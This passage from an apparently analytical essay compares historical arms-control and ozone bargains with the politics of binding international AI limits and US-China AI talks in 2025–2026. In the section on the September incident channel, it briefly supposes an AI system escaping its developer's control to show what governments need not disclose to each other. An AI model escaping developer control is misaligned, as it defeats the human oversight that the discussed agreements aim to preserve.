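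*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined this kind of analysis with a case study of South Korea and found that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The details of the guarantee may matter too. In a 2014 draft, Narang found that countries with more precise and institutionalised alliances with a nuclear power were less likely to pursue a bomb and spent less on defence.

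These results are hard to interpret because allies differ from other states to begin with. The United States often protected countries that the Soviet Union threatened, and threatened countries have the most reason to want a bomb, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But the United States may also have preferred allies that it expected to cooperate, which would make guarantees look more effective. Only ten countries are believed to have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few disputed cases can change a result. Studies of the NPT have similar problems, and their conclusions vary, according to a review published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

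Surveys can avoid part of the problem by asking the same people about different situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
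| The United States will defend them only if they spend more | 2.18 |
| The United States abandons them or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Losing the guarantee raised support by about a quarter, but average support stayed below the middle of the scale. The survey measured opinions about hypothetical events, and real abandonment might change more minds. Still, the result suggests that most of these allies also have other reasons for restraint.

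Security guarantees can also make the states that receive them fear being drawn into their protectors' wars. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that a threatened state may reject some forms of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil, for this reason. In a survey experiment in Britain, credible American nuclear guarantees increased this fear and raised support for spending more on Britain's own nuclear forces. Britain already has nuclear weapons, so the result may not apply to countries that would have to build them from scratch.

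A limit that depends on protection needs the protector to keep renewing its guarantee, and that guarantee now looks less certain than it did. Dalton (2026) notes that Italy and Sweden gave up their earlier interest in a bomb, but that some politicians and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the possible benefits of having one. South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the subject himself in 2023. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* attributes the South Korean debate mainly to North Korea's weapons, and says that doubts about American protection have made it worse. It adds that the debate cooled somewhat after Washington and Seoul issued a joint declaration on nuclear planning later in 2023.

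### India and China refuse

India had no such guarantee. China defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In the NPT negotiations, India asked for obligations on the nuclear powers and for credible security guarantees. It also wanted the right to conduct nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging harbours. American negotiators offered to carry out such explosions for other countries as a paid service, but Indian diplomats dismissed this as "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

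Other non-aligned governments shared India's complaint but drew different conclusions from it. In *Non-Aligned Meeting* (Trivedi 1967), an Indian diplomat's record of a private discussion, a Brazilian delegate accepted that the non-aligned states could not hope for an exact balance, but asked whether they were ready to sign a treaty that put no obligations on the nuclear powers.

Governments often make speeches about fairness for effect, so secret papers are better evidence of what mattered to India. In April 1968 P. N. Haksar, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, sent her a top-secret note titled *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar 1968). He wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, and recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". Indian officials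 evidently cared about discrimination in private too, but as one part of weighing India's interests.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests that year in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament, but he also cited the rise of China and continued tension with Pakistan. The treaty would have bound India and left China's weapons in place, so it did not address those dangers. A reliable security guarantee might have, but Indian envoys who sounded out Washington and Moscow in 1967 came home without one, and India did not want to join either side's alliance.

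China objected that the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests would lock in the lead of the states that already had the bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to the ban in July of that year, before China had tested a bomb. China's government proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons instead and called for a world conference of heads of government, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. On the day of its first test, 16 October 1964, the Chinese government (1964) described the ban as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and an attempt to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly. A paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists the same charge among China's main arguments, along with the claim that the powers wanted to "manacle" China.

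China joined the NPT in March 1992. Joining required little of China, because its 1964 test had made it one of the five legal nuclear powers, with no duty to disarm by any date or accept inspections. It also wanted to repair its relations with other governments after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China waited to join until it had a weapon that the treaty let it keep, but not until it matched the United States, which had more than ten thousand warheads to China's few hundred. India first tested after the treaty's cut-off date, so it could not join as a nuclear power.

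### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil also rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and both developed technology that could have led to a bomb. The two countries were rivals, but neither was far ahead. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which led to informal meetings between technical experts, as Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* recounts. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents promised in 1985 to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. They then visited each other's uranium enrichment plants, which no international inspector had checked.

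In September 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil threw a shovel of lime into a shaft the armed forces had intended for a nuclear test. Two months later he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material, with mutual inspections, the Wilson Center reports. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. ABACC sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects, under a separate agreement with both countries and ABACC.

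According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, one advantage of having neighbours inspect each other is that the inspectors have a natural motive to stop the other country from building a bomb. The arrangement also gave Argentina and Brazil equal roles in the inspections, which the NPT did not. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, once they no longer needed the treaty to reassure each other that neither was building a bomb.

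Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, said that ABACC "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". The order of events suggests a smaller role, since the presidents of Argentina and Brazil had already decided against an arms race before ABACC's inspections began. The inspections made it easier for each to believe the other. Neither country feared that the other would conquer it, so the stakes were lower than between India and China.

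### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT without nuclear weapons. In return, it received fuel for its power reactors, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States on 5 December 1994.

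In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (United Nations, 1994), the other three governments reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They promised to seek Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". All four governments agreed to consult if anyone questioned whether a signatory was keeping these commitments. None promised to fight for Ukraine or send it weapons.

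Ukraine gave up its last warhead in 1996. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris that March, but Russia did not take part. President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had made no promises. Russia also vetoed action by the Security Council. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and supplied large quantities of weapons, but sent no troops to fight.

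The assurances Ukraine received were weaker than those the Ottomans received in 1856. In both cases, Russia and other governments promised to respect the weaker state's territory. The 1856 signatories also jointly guaranteed that promise, and Britain, France and Austria agreed to treat a breach as a cause for war. Ukraine received neither commitment. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* predicts that even treaty allies of the United States will examine their guarantees more closely as concern about territorial aggression grows.

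Ukraine may still have been right to give up the weapons. It could not easily have used or maintained them, and keeping them would have isolated a new and very poor country. But the assurances it received in return did not protect it, even though it kept its side of the agreement. Any government considering giving up a capability for a written assurance now has this example to weigh.

### The ozone fund

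In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had made and used most of them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut CFC use in stages, but let developing countries that used little delay the cuts for ten years. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

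China and India stayed outside the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and extra time to comply would have delayed the cost of safer chemicals but not covered it. At a meeting in London in June 1990, members agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 and to create a fund for developing countries. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Under the draft put to negotiators, the United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), the fund would cover all agreed "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and would be in addition to existing aid.

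The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries had $160 million guaranteed, with another $80 million for China and India if they joined. Britain promised at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries have half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. An amendment agreed in London also recognised that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received, which they could point to if rich countries failed to pay. These terms eased the commitment problem more than a general promise of help would have.

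The fund opened in January 1991. China joined the protocol that June and India a year later. Both had said they would not join without help, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the fund persuaded them. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, agree that it played a key role for China. They also mention China's wish to look like a responsible country and the ambitions of the Chinese agency that would carry out the protocol.

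By the late 1990s the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries, with China receiving the most, according to *The road ahead* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The fund had paid out about $900 million by the time developing countries' first limits on CFCs took effect in 1999, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. The total later passed $2.5 billion.

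Indian critics thought the terms were poor. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* reports that the Montreal Protocol let rich countries keep a tenth of their CFC production, mainly to supply developing countries during the ten extra years those countries had to phase out CFCs, although four Indian companies already made and exported them. An unnamed diplomat blamed India's negotiators for this. India later asked for $250 million to end its CFC production, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. India received $82 million over ten years, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). It stayed in the protocol anyway, which suggests that compensation does not have to satisfy a government fully to keep it in a treaty.

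CFCs were easier to limit than weapons. A country that secretly made them gained a little money but no power over its neighbours, so countries that complied risked a thinner ozone layer but not foreign domination. American officials had also calculated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if other countries did nothing, so in the earlier game, limiting was the leader's best choice whatever the others did. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

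Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, warns against copying the protocol even for other environmental problems. An AI limit would be even less like the protocol, because AI has no substitute and governments think it affects their survival.

### The bargains compared

| Bargain | Fear addressed | Term offered | Outcome | Main reason it might not carry over to AI |
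|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, for most members | A neighbour's bomb, and losing nuclear power | Inspections, civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Nearly all states joined and most kept to it | The same chips and models serve civilian and military uses |
| West Germany and South Korea | Attack by a stronger neighbour | American protection, with a threat to withdraw it | Neither built a bomb | China has no protector, and help against an AI attack might come too late |
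| India and the NPT | Attack by China, and unequal status | Technology and talks, but no reliable guarantee | India refused and later tested weapons | Most states have little prospect of building frontier models, so they gain less by refusing |
| China, 1963 and 1992 | Being locked out of the bomb | Nothing in 1963; legal status as a nuclear power in 1992 | China refused, then joined once it was armed | No single test settles whether a state has caught up in AI |
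| Argentina and Brazil | The neighbour's secret programme | Equal inspections in both directions | Both gave up the option of a bomb | The United States and China fear each other far more |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Attack, above all by Russia | Written assurances, reactor fuel and money | Ukraine disarmed, and Russia invaded it | A state can count and remove warheads, but others can copy a model and hide it |
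| Montreal Protocol | The cost of switching to other chemicals | Ten extra years, money and technology | China and India joined, and CFC use almost ended | A state that cheats on AI could gain power over those that comply |

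## Which governments refuse binding AI limits, and the reasons they give

Nobody has yet offered states that are behind in AI a bargain like the ones that worked for ozone or nuclear weapons, so nobody knows which of them would accept one. Governments' statements, signatures and votes since 2025 are a rougher test of the idea that states reject binding limits because they fear domination. The most outspoken refusal has come from the United States, which leads in AI.

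### The American refusal

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, signed a non-binding declaration on AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this attitude into policy. It criticizes the UN, the G7, the G20 and similar bodies for too often promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or letting Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance. It recommends countering Chinese influence in those bodies, selling American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly. It also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks, so the administration does not deny that these models can be dangerous.

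That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. His administration was willing to help enforce a binding ban on biological weapons, which the United States had already given up, but not to discuss one on AI, a technology in which it leads.

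The US administration opposes international bodies even when they have no power to limit anything. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a panel of 40 scientists that will report on AI's risks and benefits but cannot forbid anything. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

Trump has resisted calls for stronger AI regulation on the ground that it could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. He has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". His argument is a reasonable objection to rules that bind only American companies, but a much weaker one to a treaty that would bind Chinese companies too, unless he thinks China would cheat.

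It is unclear whether Trump objects to all strict AI regulation or only to international regulation. He spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, using "super intelligence", or SI, his preferred name for AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports the same sentence as opposition to any "globalist" regulation. The two words sound alike, but "globalist" is perhaps more likely, since Kratsios had used it in September and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. In both versions he added that the United States would not allow it to happen.

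Trump's record suggests that he dislikes both domestic AI regulation and international commitments. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as one would expect if company lobbying mattered. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, most of which have nothing to do with advanced technology. He has also let Nvidia sell China a fairly advanced chip, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. A government that refused limits only because it feared being overtaken would be unlikely to do that. Fear of China is probably one cause of the American refusal, but the administration would have had other reasons to refuse without it.

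### What China has offered

China's official position sounds like the opposite of the American one. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for governance within the UN framework and for AI that stays under human control. It also said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use for American sanctions and export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

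Beijing also insists on being treated as an equal of the United States. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Recognition of equal status was also one of the terms that mattered to Japan in the 1920s.

China has offered very little that would bind it. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the action plan that Li presented in 2025 proposes a cap on training, computing power or capability. Its clearest offer came in 2018, when it said it wanted a protocol banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would have left it free to develop them. It also defined these weapons extremely narrowly. To count, a weapon had to be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in its effects,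 and able to learn and change beyond what its makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted them very little.

Critics think China is seeking influence. In the General Assembly every state has one vote, and most members are developing countries, many of which have close ties with China. An organisation based in Shanghai would give Beijing even more influence. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and that Chinese state media and commentators presented the partnerships as a reason for Washington to worry.

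The critics are probably right about the motive, but China might still accept a limit. Soviet governments also proposed limits for effect, and they eventually signed and broadly kept some that satellites could verify. Like the Soviet proposals, China's would restrict the leading country more than the one proposing them. A rule against "unilateral coercive measures" would end American chip controls, while a rule against uncontrollable weapons would not stop anything China is known to be doing. Washington could best test how serious Beijing is by proposing a limit that both sides could verify, but it has not done so.

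### Chip controls as a source of fear

American export controls on chips do more than any proposed treaty to persuade Chinese officials that the United States wants to keep China behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries that could legally buy the chips. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

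The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the policy on CNBC four days later. According to AsiaOne, he said keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort.

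The lack of orders is good evidence of defensive modernization. A government interested only in economic growth would normally want its companies to buy the better foreign chip, but one that fears a future embargo might prefer a worse chip whose supply nobody can cut off. Commentators quoted by Asia Times make the same argument when they say further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

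Chip controls also make it harder for both sides to agree on a treaty. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that any cap on AI would be added to the controls and lock in China's disadvantage. Dario Amodei called in September for slower AI development but also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry replied by denouncing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC News, China had already accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". The reaction does not show how Beijing would respond to a proposal for slower development without the chip controls.

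Export controls give Washington an alternative to agreement. In the earlier game, a state did best when it built and its rival held back. Export controls can produce a weak version of that outcome without the rival's consent, so as long as American officials think the controls work, they have less reason to make concessions for a mutual limit. This is why Bessent's estimate of Chinese chip-making matters. General Groves was just as confident about Soviet industry in the 1940s, and he was wrong, though advanced chips may be harder to copy than the first atomic bomb.

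### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Trump and Xi still took a modest step in May 2026, when they agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators on both sides were coordinating the subject, and expected the talks to focus on export controls and model governance. Officials who negotiate over chips could in principle trade access to them for a limit on AI, but they could also treat safety as a minor item in a trade deal.

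Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 26th both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side, and they match almost word for word, but they name the dialogue differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The two governments may simply be translating differently for their own audiences.

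Neither government defined an "incident". Stan reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, for example, nothing published so far would oblige the developer's government to admit this to its main rival.

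Kratsios soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the two leaders left unresolved.

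The November understanding is less certain because only one side has described it. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, does not mention military decisions. In that account, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither government has published an agreed text, and more than a week later neither had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,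 2026).

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI, September | White House fact sheet | Government statement | Near-identical statements |
| Incident channel, September | White House fact sheet | Government statement | Near-identical statements; "incident" undefined |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | General remark on human control of AI | None published |

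Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "major" would still need a definition, and so would taking part. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets chosen by an AI system takes part in the decision, but may have only seconds to consider each one. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was narrower and clearer because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These steps still matter. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding, and so at least admitted that rivals can limit some uses of a technology while racing to develop it. Trump's willingness to deal directly with Xi while rejecting the UN is also what one would expect from a government that dislikes international bodies more than it dislikes limits. But he has accepted no limit on building AI, either with Xi or at the UN.

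### Europe, India and the fear of dependence

Most governments behind the two leaders worry more about depending on the winner of the race than about losing it. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", that is, between dominant states and the giant companies that own most data centres. Many governments have responded with sovereign-AI programmes, which pay for data centres, models or chips under national control.

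The European Union has gone furthest in combining such a programme with binding rules. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. By then the EU had adopted the AI Act and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so fear of falling behind had not stopped European governments from accepting legal duties.

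Concern about competitiveness has since made European governments less keen on the AI Act's duties. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China, partly because of heavy regulation. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, saying this would help European companies compete. But it did not propose dropping the safety duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models, which are the closest thing in the Act to a limit on frontier AI. Nearly all those companies are American or Chinese, so keeping these duties costs European industry little. Concern about competitiveness seems to weaken rules mainly where a government's own companies bear the cost.

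Britain's position is harder to classify. It signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 but refused to sign the Paris declaration, because it thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. On its face, Britain's objection was that the declaration was too weak, but critics suspected that ministers did not want to annoy Washington. Britain plans to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030.

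South Korea has both a national programme to build its own frontier models and a law, in force since January 2026, that requires safety measures for very large ones. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt.

India states the latecomer's priorities most clearly. Its AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include the principle "Innovation over Restraint" and conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. The government has budgeted about $1.25 billion for a national mission that subsidises computing power and pays for models in Indian languages. In February 2026 India hosted a global AI summit, and both the United States and China endorsed its voluntary declaration. At the summit, Kratsios repeated that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI.

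None of these governments has had to vote on a cap on frontier AI. India's history with the NPT suggests that it would resist a cap that let the leaders keep stronger models than everyone else. The smaller European states might well support a cap, because it would mostly restrict companies outside Europe.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, are the only use of AI on which governments have discussed a binding ban in detail for years. The main talks have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and to report by the review conference in November 2026.

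The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even if the review conference adopts a protocol, it will take effect only six months after 20 states have ratified it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, will not get the binding treaty he wanted by the end of 2026.

More than 120 states say they support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Votes in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, have become the better record of who objects. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, India, Belarus and Mali against and China abstaining. Indian diplomats have argued that a binding instrument would be premature, and that any measures should not widen the technological gap between states. Pakistan, weaker than India in both AI and conventional forces, has wanted a ban since 2013. Both countries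 are far behind the leaders in AI, but India would lose more from a ban than Pakistan would.

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, though it opposed a new treaty. In November 2025, a committee approved that year's resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both voting against it. America led in AI throughout, and the obvious difference was a new president. The change was probably not a response to DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which may have shrunk America's lead and given its officials more to fear. The administration had been hostile to AI rules since its first week, when it revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and DeepSeek's model was only days old.

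Governments have also been reluctant to accept voluntary rules. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

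### Whether being behind predicts refusal

The positions of the main governments as of December 2026 were roughly these:

| Government | Position in AI | Fear it expresses | Stance on binding limits | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | China will overtake it | Rejects global rules; accepts talks with China | Company lobbying; dislike of international bodies |
| China | Close second in models, further behind in chips | American containment and monopoly | Supports a UN role; offers little that would bind it | A bid for influence among developing countries |
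| European Union | Behind, with a few capable developers | Dependence and economic decline | Binding rules at home, some now delayed | Pressure from its own industry |
| Britain | Behind, with strong research | Dependence | Signed the Council of Europe convention, but not the Paris declaration | Wish to stay close to Washington |
| India | Behind, with a large state programme | A wider technological gap | Prefers voluntary rules; voted against the 2023 weapons resolution | Freedom to arm against China and Pakistan |
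| Russia | Far behind | Western monopoly of AI | Has voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons | It is fighting a war with drones |
| Most other states | No frontier developer | Dependence and exclusion | Many want a treaty on autonomous weapons | They have little to give up |

Being behind in AI is a poor predictor of whether a state will refuse binding limits. Nearly every state is behind, and most of those that have taken a position on autonomous weapons support a treaty. Fear of losing a lead better explains the position of the United States, but it is the only country in the lead, and its votes changed when its government did. The Biden administration was more willing to sign declarations than Trump's has been, but it never offered to accept a binding cap on frontier models either. Reluctance to accept such a cap may therefore come with being ahead, while the open hostility to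 international bodies is specific to the Trump administration.

The United States, Russia and India, which object to binding limits, each have a military rival, a weapons programme that a limit might restrict, and some hope of using AI to gain an advantage. Pakistan also has a rival, but expects a ban to hold India back more than itself. Soviet governments judged arms limits in much the same way, by how each one would change the gap with their rival. On this reading, defensive modernization explains part of the behaviour of China, India and Russia, which want to catch up, and much less of the behaviour of countries that only want to avoid dependence.

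This evidence has a serious weakness because states give up little when they support limits on technology they cannot build. Some of the 120 would probably change their minds if they acquired the technology, as China's attitude to nuclear treaties changed once it had the bomb. American and Chinese officials have so far turned down declarations, panels and general principles. Neither government has had to respond to a draft treaty that specified how many chips each side could keep, who would inspect them and what China would receive for staying behind.

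## What could be offered to governments that fear falling behind in AI

A treaty that tested Washington and Beijing would have to state the five terms of the bargaining view as specific numbers and duties. Some of these terms suit AI much better than others.

### Protection from AI-enabled attack

A guarantee to a middle power would have to take effect before any attack. An ally could promise early access to its best models to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and banks. A promise to retaliate would be less useful, because the victim may be unable to prove who attacked. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point about cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND.

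China has no protector, but it has nuclear weapons. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its control systems from networks. If Fearon is right, China already has much of the protection that a guarantee would give it.

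Miles Brundage warns in his paper that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it merely believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. The most useful offer to China may therefore be a mutual promise to keep AI-enabled cyber operations away from nuclear command systems, though neither side could easily check that the other was keeping it.

### How much computing power each side could keep

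Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the latecomer has 15.

| Limit | Leader | Latecomer | Leader's advantage | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 15 | 6.7 times | The latecomer, if it expects to catch up |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 times | The latecomer, and perhaps the leader |
| Equal cap of 50 | 50 | Up to 50 | None, once the latecomer has built up | The leader |

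The cut could hurt the latecomer more than the freeze, even though both keep the ratio between the two sides the same. If training a frontier model takes 10 units, the latecomer can do it with its current 15 but not with the 7.5 left after the cut, while the leader could still train five at once. The equal cap would suit the latecomer, but the leader would have to switch off half its machines while its rival more than tripled its own. Anthropic openly makes the leader's objection, saying that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid "squandering" their advantage.

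Whether the latecomer should refuse a freeze depends on what would happen without one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, from the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. If the two sides in the example added computing power in that ratio, the latecomer would add 4 units while the leader added 100, and the leader's advantage would rise from 6.7 times to 10.5 times.

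A government that believed this forecast might prefer the freeze, as Kato Tomosaburo preferred a fixed ratio to a race Japan would lose. But Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls, which Chinese officials may hope to overcome by building their own chip-making machines. Nvidia and Huawei are also only rough stand-ins for the United States and China, since Nvidia sells worldwide and China has other sources of chips.

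A compromise might cut the leader from 100 units to 60 and let the latecomer build up from 15 to 30. The leader would keep a two-to-one advantage. Either could still refuse, but each would have less to object to than under the simpler limit it likes least.

The real gap between the largest single sites is wider than in the example. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger complex in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts use as a standard unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, so if Colossus 2 counts as 100 units, Horinger has about 7. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

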